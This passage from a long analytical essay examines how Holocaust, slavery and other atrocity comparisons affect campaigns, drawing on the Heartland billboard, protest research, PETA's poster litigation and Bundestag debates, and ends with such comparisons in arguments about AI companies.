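That estimate came from a group that was urging companies to boycott Heartland, so it may be too high. Heartland also had other problems. In February the scientist Peter Gleick had tricked it into giving him internal papers, including a list of donors, and the General Motors Foundation had left before the billboard went up. *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* reports that Bast admitted in May that the advertisement had done serious harm, but also blamed his own weakness in managing money. Still, State Farm and Eli Lehrer, who ran the Washington office, both gave the billboard as their reason for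 leaving.

Heartland was unusually at risk of losing allies because some of them disagreed with it about the climate. Lehrer's project aimed to cut federal subsidies for flood insurance, which encourage people to build on vulnerable coasts. It had brought free-market conservatives together with environmentalists and insurers who took global warming seriously. These partners could ignore Heartland's other work until Heartland compared people who shared their view to a murderer. A campaign whose members all agree is at less risk when it insults outsiders, which may be partly why PETA came through its own scandal so easily.

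The Illinois coal lobby and the Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank, stepped in to help pay for the conference, and the coal lobby's chief called criticism of the billboard "pointless". Heartland removed 18 names from the list of experts on its website in the following weeks. But the total rose from 279 just after the billboard appeared to 307 the next January, according to *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism of the Heartland Institute* (2013), a post on Scholars and Rogues, a blog critical of Heartland.

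### Extreme protest

Researchers have studied shocking protests much more than shocking comparisons. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which 3,399 participants learned about movements that used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, people supported the movement less when its tactics were extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. They thought the extreme tactics immoral, felt less sympathy for the protesters and identified with them less.

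Sympathisers reacted much as everyone else did. Liberals thought worse of protesters who stopped Donald Trump's supporters from driving to a rally. In *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020), Feinberg says that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

Activists seem not to expect backlash. In a pilot study of 121 activists, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally believed these tactics would win public support.

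Later research has mostly found that climate protesters become unpopular but their cause does not. A team led by Jarren Nylund asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain to read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Both the Australians and the British thought less of the activists who staged the blockade. The British participants were also asked about climate change itself, and those who had read about the blockade were more concerned about it and more willing to act. Nylund suggested to the magazine Anthropocene (*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025) that people separate the activists from the cause more easily on climate change than on some other issues.

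Just Stop Oil is a British group known for blocking roads and throwing soup at a Van Gogh. In 2022 only 18.1 per cent of people polled supported its protests, but support for the climate policies it wanted had not fallen, the researchers reported in Waging Nonviolence (2022). Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, likewise conclude that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's plans to cut emissions. They found that it made politicians talk about new oil and gas licences, but they are less sure how it affected support for the climate movement.

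In a recent trial, 2,573 British adults each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests and were compared with 649 people who had read nothing. In the preliminary results, readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more likely to support environmental policies, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, thinks the protests probably did more good than harm, though only six of 12 colleagues polled leaned towards the same view of the results.

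The reaction also depends on who is protesting. *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements* (De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, 2025) describes a Dutch experiment with 2,528 people that attributed the same actions to either farmers or climate activists. The farmers kept more public support.

We can learn more about tactics than about words from all these experiments. Dolan lists inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme behaviours that Feinberg and colleagues tested, but insulting language isn't the same as a historical comparison, and most of the protests in this research involved blockades or damage. A comparison is easier to ignore than a blockade, but it can also insult people in a way a blockade doesn't, by likening them to Nazis. If people do react to comparisons as they react to protests, a comparison will usually harm the group that makes it more than the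 group's cause. That would matter most to a group that needs to be liked because it wants to recruit members or take part in negotiations.

### Attention and radical flanks

Scandal also brings attention. In one survey, about 92 per cent of British adults had heard of Just Stop Oil, making it one of the country's best-known campaign groups. Few people become activists, so a group can annoy most of the public and still gain committed supporters. However, there is no good evidence on how many people join campaigns because of atrocity comparisons.

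These comparisons may also benefit other groups in the movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s, and found that white donors gave more to moderate groups as more radical ones emerged. He called this the radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its radical ones. The effect can also be negative, if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do.

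*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an invented animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. The first group either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as pouring animals' blood over meat lorries, and had some members who advocated violence against farmers. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. All participants read the same description of the second group.

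In one experiment, support for a moderate group averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale when another group marched peacefully, and 5.25 when that group used radical tactics. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. The moderates apparently looked more reasonable beside the radicals, so people identified with them more. The radical tactics didn't reduce support for the wider cause in either experiment.

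The animal rights group that used radical tactics lost 0.95 points as a result, about four times what the moderate group gained. A movement might accept that exchange, but the radical group probably wouldn't.

The result about aims matters more for people who make atrocity comparisons. The demand to end all use of animals reduced support for the group making it by 1.93 points, even more than radical tactics did, yet it did not significantly raise support for the moderate group. Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates in the climate experiment either. Simpson and colleagues suspect that most of the public gives more weight to actions than to words. A comparison with slavery or the Holocaust consists of words, and it often comes with a radical demand. If the public treats the comparison as it treats such demands, PETA's panels would have hurt PETA without helping gentler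 animal charities, though nobody has tested this directly.

The design probably favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily contrast them. It also left out the moderates' opponents, such as meat companies, which in real politics would try to persuade the public that all animal advocates think alike.

A British study looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic for much of a week. Hallam, a co-founder of the group, was sentenced in 2024 to five years in prison for his part in planning these protests. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended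 to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. These figures come from an early report, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. The study was later published in a journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

The annual United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time, and people following news of it might have both warmed to Friends of the Earth and noticed the protests. The researchers reply that those people should then have become more supportive of climate policies too, but increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with increased support for such policies. This is a reasonable reply, but a survey without a comparison group can't rule out the conference as the explanation. The researchers also found signs of polarisation. Among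 people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less.

### The comparisons nobody remembers

The three scandals are easy to study because they left press statements, cancelled contracts and lists of departing donors. Comparisons that offend nobody leave no such records. Hallam's book is one example. Hochschartner gives another from James Baldwin, who in a 1972 book repeatedly likened the treatment of Black Americans to that of Jews under the Nazis. Baldwin's reputation did not suffer much for it.

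If campaigners make 1,000 atrocity comparisons in a year and ten of them drive allies away, a researcher who searches newspapers may find only those ten and 20 others that caused a smaller fuss. She would conclude that a third of such comparisons drive allies away, when the true share is 1%.

The records can also understate how many allies these comparisons drive away. State Farm announced its departure on Facebook, but most people who leave a cause just stop paying or stop coming to meetings. A funder may turn down an application without giving a reason. Campaigners who rely on cautious partners may also avoid these comparisons, leaving them mostly to those with little to lose. In that case, a church or a trade union could learn very little about its own risks from the survival of a group like PETA.

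Research on radical flanks has the same weakness. Simpson and colleagues quote Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock's complaint that it reflects "biases of case selection and context". To avoid this, researchers would need to study comparisons whether or not they caused a scandal. They could collect every speech and press release from a random sample of campaign groups over ten years, identify the atrocity comparisons, and test whether membership and income fell more in the following year at the groups that made them than at similar groups that made none.

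### Members, money and laws

Without such a study, most claims about lasting damage are guesses. Extinction Rebellion has never had a formal membership roll, so nobody can count the people who left because of Hallam. XR Jews stayed, which is some evidence that the people with most reason to be hurt did not leave in large numbers. The first pandemic lockdowns began soon after the restorative process ended and would have hidden any later effect on protest attendance.

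Heartland's tax filings, published in ProPublica's *Heartland Institute*, are more informative. Its revenue rose from $4.57 million in 2011 to $5.33 million in 2012, the year of the billboard, then fell to $4.78 million in 2013 and rose to $6.74 million in 2014. Heartland ended 2012 owing about $273,000 more than it owned, but the shortfall had already been $158,000 a year earlier. It might have raised even more without the billboard, but other donors evidently replaced the companies that left, and its finances held up much better than newspaper coverage in May 2012 suggested. Revenue had fallen to $3.35 million by 2024, but too much had happened in 12 years to blame one advertisement.

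Heartland recovered its funding more easily than its partners. Lehrer and his colleagues set up their own think tank, the R Street Institute, and continued to work on flood insurance. Heartland had lost its place in that alliance, but the scandal did not stop the legislation. In July 2012, two months after the billboard, Congress passed a law to reduce the subsidies they had campaigned against, though Congress reversed many of the cuts in 2014.

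## Does the country change the reception?

In March 2004, PETA had the same seven posters ready for Germany and Austria. Similar posters had already been on display in the United States for a year. A Berlin court stopped the German campaign before it began. The posters went on display in Vienna, and Austria's Supreme Court later refused to ban them.

The country therefore strongly affects what campaigners are allowed to show. It seems to have less effect on who objects, since Jewish leaders or Holocaust survivors protested in all three places. Its effect on the general public is mostly unknown, because researchers have rarely tested the same comparison in different countries.

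### One set of posters, three countries

The European Court of Human Rights' *PETA Deutschland v. Germany* (2012) describes the posters in PETA's campaign "The Holocaust on Your Plate". One showed naked, starving prisoners beside starving cattle, under the heading "walking skeletons". Another showed a heap of human corpses beside a heap of slaughtered pigs. A third showed prisoners on their bunks beside hens in battery cages, under the heading "if animals are concerned, everybody becomes a Nazi", which echoed Isaac Bashevis Singer. The poster that gave the campaign its name carried the claim that 12 million people had died in the Holocaust and that Europeans killed as many animals for food every hour.

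In the United States, Abraham Foxman, a Holocaust survivor who led the Anti-Defamation League, called the comparison abhorrent, and the Holocaust museum in Washington told PETA to stop using its photographs. One American who saw the campaign in 2003 later commented online that it "immediately turned my indifference towards PETA to loathing". But an American court could almost certainly not have banned the posters, because the First Amendment strongly protects offensive speech on public questions. In 2011 the Supreme Court sided with protesters who had held signs reading "Thank God for Dead Soldiers" near a soldier's funeral.

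So PETA's American critics had to rely on persuasion and shame, which had some effect. In May 2005 Ingrid Newkirk apologized for the pain the exhibit had caused, though three months later PETA was showing its slavery exhibit in New Haven. Its German branch defended the posters in court for another seven years.

The plaintiffs in Berlin were the president and two vice-presidents of the Central Council of Jews in Germany. All three had survived the Holocaust as children, and one had lost her family in it. They relied on their personality rights, which in German law protect a person's honour and standing and let them ask a court to stop a threatened violation.

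The Berlin judges agreed with PETA that the posters expressed an opinion, that the constitution protects even offensive opinions, and that PETA wanted to criticise farming rather than debase the dead. But they thought an ordinary viewer would take the posters to put prisoners and animals on the same level. The German constitution puts human dignity at its centre and mentions animals only marginally, so the judges called the comparison arbitrary. They thought PETA was exploiting the prisoners' debasement to get better housing for laying hens. They declined to say whether animal suffering can be compared to human suffering, which they considered a question for philosophers. They did not weigh PETA's freedom of speech against the plaintiffs' rights, as courts usually do, because they found that the posters violated human dignity, which the constitution calls inviolable.

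In its 2009 ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court doubted that last step. It reasoned that reusing photographs of people the Nazis had degraded did not necessarily degrade those people again, and that PETA had implied only that the two kinds of suffering were equal. The judges left the injunction in place on a narrower ground, finding it acceptable to conclude that the campaign made the victims' fate look banal and that this affected the three plaintiffs' personality rights. They also cited earlier rulings that Jews living in Germany see themselves as a group singled out by fate, to whom everyone else owes a special moral obligation.

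Germany's highest judges accepted the charge of trivialisation but were doubtful about dehumanisation. They considered what PETA had meant, whereas Cantens worries about what viewers see. The courts had little evidence of what viewers saw in the campaign. The Central Council told the Strasbourg court that all of the more than 100,000 Jews it represented would feel wronged. PETA answered that many Jews would not, and that some had helped to plan the campaign. The judgment mentions no survey from either side.

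The plaintiffs in Vienna were also Jewish citizens who said they had survived the Holocaust. In 2006 the Austrian Supreme Court doubted that the posters affected them directly, and thought any insult was collective and touched each person only to a limited degree. It ruled that PETA had a legitimate interest in raising its subject, even in a drastic way. It also saw some good in the posters, because the photographs recorded real events and revived the memory of the genocide. Friedberg believes nearly the opposite, that crude analogies make people forget how the genocide came about. Neither she nor the court cites evidence from people who had seen the posters.

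Legal doctrine is a likelier explanation than German guilt for the difference between the German and Austrian rulings on PETA. Austria had also belonged to the Reich, from 1938, and it too punishes Holocaust denial. The British writer David Irving was in an Austrian prison for that offence when Austria's Supreme Court ruled for PETA. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice had held in a 1979 Holocaust denial case that any person of Jewish origin, even someone born after the war, could sue over a violation of personality rights. The German courts let the plaintiffs use this rule against PETA, though PETA protested that it had denied nothing. The German government explained the difference by history instead, and told the European Court of Human Rights that it was hardly conceivable that a German court would decide as the Austrian court had. The two explanations overlap, since the 1979 rule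 was itself a response to the Nazi past.

### Strasbourg and the two judges who wanted one rule

PETA's German branch complained to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2009, and in November 2012 the court ruled unanimously that Germany had not violated PETA's freedom of expression. The judges accepted that factory farming is a matter of public interest, so Germany needed weighty reasons to stop PETA from speaking about it. They found those reasons in "the specific context of the German past" and in the German government's belief that it has a special obligation towards Jews living in the country. They also counted it against PETA that it faced no criminal penalty, that the order covered only seven posters, and that it had not shown it lacked other ways of drawing attention to animals. They added that courts in other countries might handle such a case differently.

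Boštjan Zupančič, joined by Dean Spielmann, agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. If the justification for the ban was Germany's past, he wrote, the same posters would be acceptable in Austria and in other countries "ranging from Azerbaijan in the east to Iceland in the west". He thought they were unacceptable everywhere. He cited Kant's principle that every human being must be treated as an end, and argued that PETA was using people in a concentration camp as an instrument for promoting animal rights.

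Zupančič exaggerated what his colleagues had decided. They ruled that Germany may ban the posters, but did not decide whether Iceland may. Davis's point that museums also use the Holocaust for a purpose is an objection to his principle. He avoided it by calling animal protection a "lesser purpose", but PETA disputes that it is lesser. He was also wrong to suppose that no reasonable person could have defended such a comparison a few decades earlier, since Singer had published one by 1972.

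Still, he had found a weak point in the ruling. If the posters wrong survivors by using their suffering, they wrong a survivor in Reykjavik as much as one in Berlin. The best reply is probably that the same words can mean something different in Germany. Americans would read "everybody becomes a Nazi" as a condemnation of eating animals, while Germans can also take it to mean that their grandparents were no worse than anyone else. This would be a good reason for a special German rule, although the court didn't spell it out in the judgment.

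Some critics thought the ban was wrong in Germany as well. Inforrm, a blog about media law, pointed out that a character created by the novelist J. M. Coetzee constantly compares animals to Holocaust victims, and that nobody sought an injunction against Coetzee. But he presents the comparison in a long argument, without photographs of real prisoners.

Justia's *The European Court of Human Rights Upholds German Ban*, a column by an American vegan whose parents survived the Holocaust, calls PETA's posters a strategic mistake but rejects the idea that valuing pigs means devaluing people. The columnist suspects that much of the offence comes instead from being cast as a perpetrator. Some of the people who object to PETA's comparison laugh at the "Soup Nazi" in the television comedy *Seinfeld*, surely a more frivolous use of the word, but that joke casts them as victims of a rude shopkeeper. If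 this is right, the posters should offend people wherever they eat meat, and the country should not matter much.

### Auschwitz in the Bundestag

German politicians have used Auschwitz in their own arguments, though German judges may be strict about it. On 15 June 1983 the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, debated NATO's plan to station new American nuclear missiles in the country that autumn if talks with the Soviet Union failed. Joschka Fischer, a member of the Greens, who had won their first seats in March, had just told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that he found it morally frightening that preparing for mass destruction was still not taboo after Auschwitz. He said the preparations this time followed the East-West conflict, not racial ideology.

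Heiner Geißler, the Christian Democratic minister for youth, family and health, raised the interview himself. He paraphrased it from memory and complained that anyone who connected Auschwitz with the nuclear deterrent of a free democracy was confusing people. He then said that the pacifism of the 1930s had differed little in its reasoning from the pacifism of the present. The stenographic record of the Bundestag (1983) gives his next words as "dieser Pazifismus der 30er Jahre hat Auschwitz erst möglich gemacht" (it was this pacifism of the 1930s that made Auschwitz possible).

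He reasoned that pacifist opinion had weakened Britain and France, that their weakness had encouraged Hitler to start a war, and that the murder of millions would not have been possible without the war. He then warned that if the West disarmed on its own, the result would be a worldwide "Archipel GULag", after the Soviet labour camps. He made both of these atrocity comparisons within a few minutes, in reply to an earlier one.

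The chamber was in uproar when Petra Kelly of the Greens told Geißler that the phrase "atomares Auschwitz", a nuclear Auschwitz, came from Archbishop Hunthausen. This was nearly right, but Hunthausen's original phrase named Puget Sound. The version that reached Bonn left out the place, and with it his point about the people who lived there.

Hildegard Hamm-Brücher, whose Free Democrats governed in coalition with Geißler's party, asked what pacifism had to do with the hatred of Jews, and said Germans had been killing Jews or driving them abroad long before Auschwitz. Ernst Waltemathe, a Social Democrat, said his grandfather and other relatives had been pacifists and had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. He asked whether Geißler held them responsible for their own deaths. Geißler denied blaming anyone. He said he meant pacifists in the democracies, who had been free to win influence, not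 those in Germany, whom the Nazis had locked up and killed.

His claim has some historical truth. Pacifist feeling made it harder for British and French leaders to threaten war. But Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who signed the Munich agreement, was not a pacifist, as another Social Democrat pointed out. Western weakness was at most one condition among many, and it does not explain why the Nazis wanted to murder Jews.

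Eight days later the Social Democrats moved that the chancellor dismiss him. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 10/16* (1983) records that Jürgen Schmude, who spoke for the motion, began by saying that his party also objected to the Greens' linking of nuclear deterrence with Auschwitz, because the link hides the full extent of the crime. Wolfgang Schäuble, for the Christian Democrats, accused Fischer of abusing the victims of the Nazis.

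Fischer answered by reading out his whole statement, including a sentence his opponents had left out, saying that he was not drawing an analogy with Auschwitz. In his view, Auschwitz came from a government's will to exterminate, whereas a nuclear holocaust would come from error, overconfidence and the pressure of circumstances. Lifton resisted this distinction when Buruma later pressed it on him, but Fischer conceded it at once. He still thought that Auschwitz should warn people against any preparation for mass killing.

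Geißler said he should have spoken of the war and not of Auschwitz, admitted that using the word in this context was problematic, and repeated that he was sorry if he had hurt Waltemathe or others the Nazis had persecuted. But he stood by what he called the core of his statement. The motion failed by 279 votes to 210. Hamm-Brücher, who had called Geißler's words unbearable, was the only member to abstain.

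Geißler kept his post, while Roger Hallam, 36 years later, lost his German publisher almost at once. The two men said different things, but Geißler also had the support of a parliamentary majority, while Hallam had only a protest movement that was already tired of him. German elites can evidently be lenient toward one of their own.

Fischer had learned from Auschwitz that no state should prepare to kill on that scale, while Geißler had learned that democracies must be strong enough to stop the next Hitler. Both lessons can be drawn from the same history, but each man thought the other was misusing the memory of the dead. Fischer later moved towards Geißler's view. As foreign minister in 1999, he defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia to his own party by saying he believed in both "never again war" and "never again Auschwitz".

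These debates show in detail how one country's politicians behaved, but not whether that behavior was unusual. Americans argued over Munich and Vietnam in much the same way before the Gulf War. To show that politicians differ by country, someone would have to count how often those in several countries make such comparisons and how often colleagues rebuke them.

### Do Germans resent the reminder?

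The theory of secondary antisemitism predicts that the German public will react especially badly to Holocaust comparisons. A remark attributed to the Israeli psychoanalyst Zvi Rex expresses the idea: "The Germans will never forgive the Jews for Auschwitz." According to the theory, reminders of the Holocaust make Germans feel guilty, and some relieve the guilt by thinking worse of Jews.

Roland Imhoff and Rainer Banse published the first experimental support for the theory in *Ongoing Victim Suffering Increases Prejudice* (2009). German psychology students filled in a questionnaire about Jews. Three months later they read a text about Auschwitz that said either that Jews were still suffering from its consequences or that it had no direct implications for Jews today. The researchers also attached half of the students to electrodes and told them these would reveal any lies. Then all the students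 answered the questionnaire again.

After reading about continuing suffering, students without the electrodes expressed less prejudice than before, while those who thought the machine would catch them lying expressed more. Imhoff and Banse concluded that the reminder had increased prejudice and that people normally hid it. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, when science blogs reported the finding, some readers responded with antisemitic remarks, telling Jews to stop "whining about the Holocaust".

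If the finding were sound, German campaigners who invoked the Holocaust would risk stirring up hostility to its victims. But it rested on only 48 students, about a dozen in each of the four groups. Another 15 took part in the second session but were left out of the analysis because they misremembered whether the text had mentioned continuing suffering. Thirteen of them had read the version that did mention it, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than the text they had read.

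Imhoff then tried to explain the effect but could not reproduce it. *In Search of Experimental Evidence for Secondary Antisemitism* (Imhoff and Messer, 2019) reports eight further studies. The first used the same text on 83 people, again with a supposed lie detector, and found no effect. The second compared the Holocaust with the Japanese massacre of Chinese civilians at Nanking to test whether Germans turned only against the victims of Germans, and found no sign that they did.

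The researchers next tried subtler measures. In three studies they used images to reconstruct how people remembered the face of a Jewish man or woman they had read about. After a mention of the Holocaust, the remembered face looked less warm in one study, warmer in another and about the same in the third. In the summer of 2014, during a war in Gaza, the researchers surveyed 296 people in the centre of Cologne. Those who had first read about the Holocaust did not agree more with harsh criticism of Israel than those who had not. In the last study, a reminder of the Holocaust did not reduce students' sympathy for Israelis under rocket fire.

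Across the eight studies, the average effect was almost exactly zero. Imhoff and Messer call the 2009 experiment "severely underpowered" and think it may well have been a false positive. A weak effect could still exist, since their own studies were fairly small and none repeated the original exactly, but campaigners have no good reason to expect one.

Even if the result had been solid, the studies couldn't have shown that Germans react differently from Austrians or Americans, because all of the participants were living in Germany. The studies also tested reminders of the Holocaust, not claims that something else, such as a submarine or a chicken farm, resembled it.

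### Israel

Israeli politicians and protesters have used Holocaust comparisons against one another for decades, even though Israelis might be expected to find them the most offensive. In January 2014 the Knesset gave preliminary approval to a bill that would have made it a crime to call someone a Nazi outside settings such as teaching, but it never became law.

Israeli animal advocates have been equally blunt. Gary Yourofsky, an American campaigner who speaks of an "animal holocaust", became famous in Israel after activists added Hebrew subtitles to one of his filmed lectures. In October 2012 activists in Tel Aviv had themselves branded in public with the number 269, taken from a calf's ear tag, in a country where some Holocaust survivors still had numbers tattooed on their arms. Veganism grew quickly in Israel over the next few years. Campaigners sometimes credit Yourofsky, but his lecture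 also included slaughterhouse footage and practical advice about food, and many Israelis already ate meals without meat or dairy for religious reasons. The growth shows only that the comparison did not prevent the movement from succeeding.

Better evidence comes from the experiment on Zelensky's speeches, which comes closest to measuring a difference between countries. His appeal to the Holocaust raised support for Ukraine among Israelis but not among Germans. Several Israeli politicians had nevertheless condemned the speech at the time. Yoaz Hendel, the communications minister, said that he admired Zelensky but that the history of the Holocaust could not be rewritten. A campaigner who judged the comparison only by the politicians' reactions would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

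That experiment does not isolate the effect of nationality either, because the speeches differed, and Germans as dissatisfied with their government as the Israelis were with theirs might have responded the same way.

### Hiroshima and Auschwitz

Japanese peace activists could compare the Holocaust with an atrocity in their own country, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. In February 1962 the Buddhist monk Satō Gyōtsū and three companions began a march from Hiroshima to Auschwitz, arriving the following January. Later activists founded a Hiroshima-Auschwitz committee and tried to build a museum near Hiroshima to commemorate both places. The historian Ran Zwigenberg argues that pairing the two names presented both as crimes against humanity in general and made it easy to say little about who had committed them.

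The pairing was convenient in Japan, which had been Germany's ally, because it puts the Japanese beside the Jews as victims and leaves out the people whom Japanese soldiers killed. The marchers could hardly avoid noticing that omission in Singapore, where people were then uncovering the remains of Chinese civilians whom the Japanese army had massacred in 1942.

In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of Americans said the use of atomic bombs on Japan had been justified, compared with 14 per cent of Japanese. A speaker who pairs Hiroshima with Auschwitz will presumably meet more resistance in the United States than in Japan. But Pew did not ask about the pairing, and an American who thinks the bombing was justified may still fear a nuclear war.

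The role a comparison gives its audience also affects how it is received. The Japanese activists asked their compatriots to see themselves as victims, while Hunthausen asked Americans near Puget Sound to see themselves as accomplices, a role few people in any country would welcome.

### Slavery in Britain and the United States

The same point may explain why slavery comparisons seem safer in Britain. British schoolchildren have long learned about William Wilberforce, and a campaigner who invokes abolition invites a British audience to identify with the people who ended slavery. British owners also kept most of their slaves in the Caribbean, out of sight of the British public, whereas Americans kept slaves in their own country, fought a war over slavery and then lived under segregation for much of the following century.

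The share of people with a personal reason to object also differs between the United States and Britain. About one American in eight is Black, and most Black Americans descend from people enslaved in the country. In England and Wales, about one person in 25 is Black, and only about one in 100 identifies as Black Caribbean. The local president of the NAACP objected to PETA's exhibit in New Haven. The NAACP has branches across the United States, and Britain has no counterpart of the same size.

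This is only a plausible guess, because researchers do not seem to have tested the same slavery comparison on British and American audiences, and British attitudes may be changing. In June 2020 protesters in Bristol pulled down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston and threw it into the harbour, which suggests that at least some Britons no longer think of Britain's history with slavery mainly as a national success. The Pinochet comparison persuaded only Chileans who were already sympathetic, which is another reason not to treat a country as a single audience.

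## Which comparisons are used about AI, and what does the evidence imply?

People who argue about AI have compared it, or the companies that build it, to tobacco, nuclear weapons, colonial empires, slavery and the Holocaust. Nobody seems to have tested these comparisons experimentally in messages about AI, so campaigners must predict their effects mostly from campaigns for earlier causes. That evidence suggests a plain account of what a company knew and did will persuade the public about as well as an atrocity comparison, and will put off fewer of the people whose help campaigners need.

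### Tobacco

In a CBS interview broadcast in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers of their products could end up like cigarette and opioid makers. Campaigners usually use this comparison to criticize an industry, but Amodei used it to explain why his own company talks so much about danger. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He answered that people can check some of his claims now, while others depend on the future.

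AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, published a nearly opposite argument in April 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives announce that their products might one day wipe out civilisation. Even the nuclear power industry, he writes, always played down the risk of a catastrophe. He thinks the AI executives' warnings draw politicians' attention away from documented problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and imply that only the companies that make such powerful systems can control them.

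Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, on his account, she pushed to water down the EU's AI Act. This suggests that the warnings were useful to the companies, but not that they were insincere, since an executive who feared extinction could still have signed the letter and carried on building. The cigarette makers agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting, and Kayser-Bril doubts that the AI executives did the same.

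His argument does show why the tobacco comparison fits AI awkwardly. "Exxon Knew" worked as a slogan because Exxon's advertisements cast doubt on what its scientists had found. Amodei, by contrast, has told Congress that AI could soon help people make biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. Nobody can plausibly accuse him of hiding that AI might be dangerous. The comparison would fit well if a company warned about AI in general but concealed a bad test result for the model it was selling. It also fits some older products. Kayser-Bril notes that when Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive systems in a March 2026 trial, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them.

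### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The best-known nuclear comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in 2023. It listed the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and three other leaders of Anthropic signed it. The statement gives AI the same priority as nuclear war but doesn't liken it to a bomb or accuse anyone, which is probably one reason people who run AI companies could sign it.

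In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of the public agreed and 26 per cent disagreed with the CAIS statement, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36 per cent of those who disagreed thought other priorities were more important, often climate change. Comparing AI with other dangers can lead people to dispute which matters more.

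AI governance researchers also rely heavily on comparisons to nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), these comparisons often serve purposes that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, someone can study how inspectors verified arms treaties without believing that AI works like a nuclear weapon.

Supporters of AI cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, with approval. When President Trump launched a federal programme to use AI in science in November 2025, his executive order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Critics cite the project as a warning, because some of its scientists came to regret their work. People can also draw opposite advice from Munich and the St. Louis.

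The AI researcher Andrew Ng prefers to compare AI to nuclear power. He warns that exaggerated fears could hold back AI as they held back reactors. Countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal instead, so the harm he has in mind was real. His comparison still depends on his judgement that the fears about AI are exaggerated, which his opponents dispute.

The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in a 2023 manifesto, writing that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He named no historical crime, but he cast cautious people as killers, much as atrocity comparisons do. He also treated deaths that may never happen as though someone had already caused them, which is the same mistake campaigners make when they call AI developers murderers.

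### Should campaigners call AI developers evil?

In 2025 Nate Soares urged people to be braver about stating their fears of AI. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, replied in an online discussion that courage also meant being willing to "label other people evil when they're doing evil things". He wanted the public to shun people who build, fund or defend advanced AI and treat them as "traitors to our species", but later to offer redemption to those who blew the whistle on their employers.

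Miller compared AI companies to the slave trade, factory farming and the tobacco industry, in which people who were not otherwise wicked did great harm together. He credited moral stigma with helping to end slavery and establish the taboos on chemical weapons and landmines. These examples mostly involve stigma against a practice. British abolitionists taught the public to hate slavery, but one of them, Buxton, spoke gently of slaveholders. Another participant observed that campaigns against fossil fuels, tobacco and nuclear weapons had targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, and had hardly tried to shame researchers.

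Several people in the discussion thought that AI developers were committing an atrocity but would not call them evil, because a person can do something terrible without having a bad character. One feared that a small movement loses standing when it forces onlookers to decide which side is evil. Miller answered that polls already show most people worrying about AI. Someone else pointed out that calling the slaughter of animals murder accuses nearly everyone who eats meat, which is most people, whereas very few people build AI. This gives AI campaigners an advantage over the animal movement, because most of the public can hear AI companies accused without feeling accused themselves.

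In one discussion, a participant hinted that people who build AI shared the careerism of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Another participant worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Much of his extended family had been killed in the Holocaust. He called the comparison abhorrent and said it made him not want to talk to people who made it, though he was otherwise open to those who disagreed with him about AI. The first participant, who was also Jewish, thought it irresponsible to refuse to learn anything from the Holocaust about one's own behaviour.

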